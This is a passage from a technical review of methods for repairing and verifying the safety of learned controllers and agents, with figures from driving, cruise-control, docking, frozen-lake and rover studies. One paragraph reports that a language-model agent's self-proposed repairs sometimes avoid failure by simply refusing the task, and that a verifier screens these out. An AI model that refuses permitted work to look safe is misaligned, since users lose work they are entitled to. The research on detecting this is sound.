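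Guan and Li's method freezes the original network and adds a correction that acts only in states where the original policy would eventually fail but the car can still return to a situation that the policy handles safely. The correction prevented safety incidents in 117 scenarios and caused them in 13 others. The researchers report a 48% reduction in incidents, which counts only the incidents prevented. Including the new ones, the total fell from 244 to 140, or by 43%. In theory the correction cannot affect states that the original policy handles safely, but neural networks estimate which states these are, and they make mistakes.

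Verifying a controller after repair can rule out such new failures. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, divide the state space into cells and use controllers that take one fixed action in each cell. A verifier computes a region guaranteed to contain every state the system can reach. If this region includes an unsafe state, the program steps back one action at a time until it finds a point where a different action can still avoid the failure. It changes only the affected cells and then verifies the controller again.

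This produced five provably safe controllers for a cruise control that must not hit the car in front. For comparison, the researchers retrained conventional neural networks for the same task for another 200,000 steps, and none was then safe in every simulated run. A spacecraft docking controller had been safe in only 76% of simulated runs from its starting region. It was proved safe after the program changed 3,309 of its cells, less than 0.001% of the total.

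A third controller, for a car that has to avoid two obstacles, had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, yet the verifier found a possible collision after three steps. The collision may be real but rare, or it may exist only because the computed region is too large. With 95% confidence, 1,000 safe runs show only that the risk is below 0.3%. That would satisfy a requirement that the risk be at most 1%, but Kresse and colleagues require that no run fails. Their method would have to add up probabilities to handle the bounds in this report.

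In *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026), a language-model agent proposes eight corrected versions of each of its failed runs. Some of these repairs are still unsafe, and others avoid the failure by refusing the task, so a verifier scores every proposal before the agent trains on it.

Ji and Filieri's exploring agents face the same risk. A penalty on one dangerous route makes the alternatives more attractive, including routes whose dangers the agent has not yet encountered. The statistical test can detect that the fault has moved, but it restarts after each training phase and needs another 50 episodes, during which the agent may fail repeatedly.

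Checking the finished policies would answer this question. The frozen lake has only 64 states and its transition probabilities are public, so a model checker could compute the exact risk of the learned policy and the lowest risk that any policy can achieve. The second figure would show whether the limit of 0.35 is realistic. For the Mars rover, about 1,500 simulated episodes with learning switched off would be enough to estimate a risk near 0.2 to within two percentage points. The abstraction method of Vinzent and colleagues can give upper and lower bounds on the risk of neural policies, but it requires whole-number state variables, so the rover's position would first have to be rounded.

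If the risk were still too high, a critical subsystem of the new induced chain would show where it now comes from. A subsystem in the same place as before would mean the training had not removed the fault. One elsewhere would mean either that the fault had moved or that a second one had already been there, and running the original policy through that region would show which.
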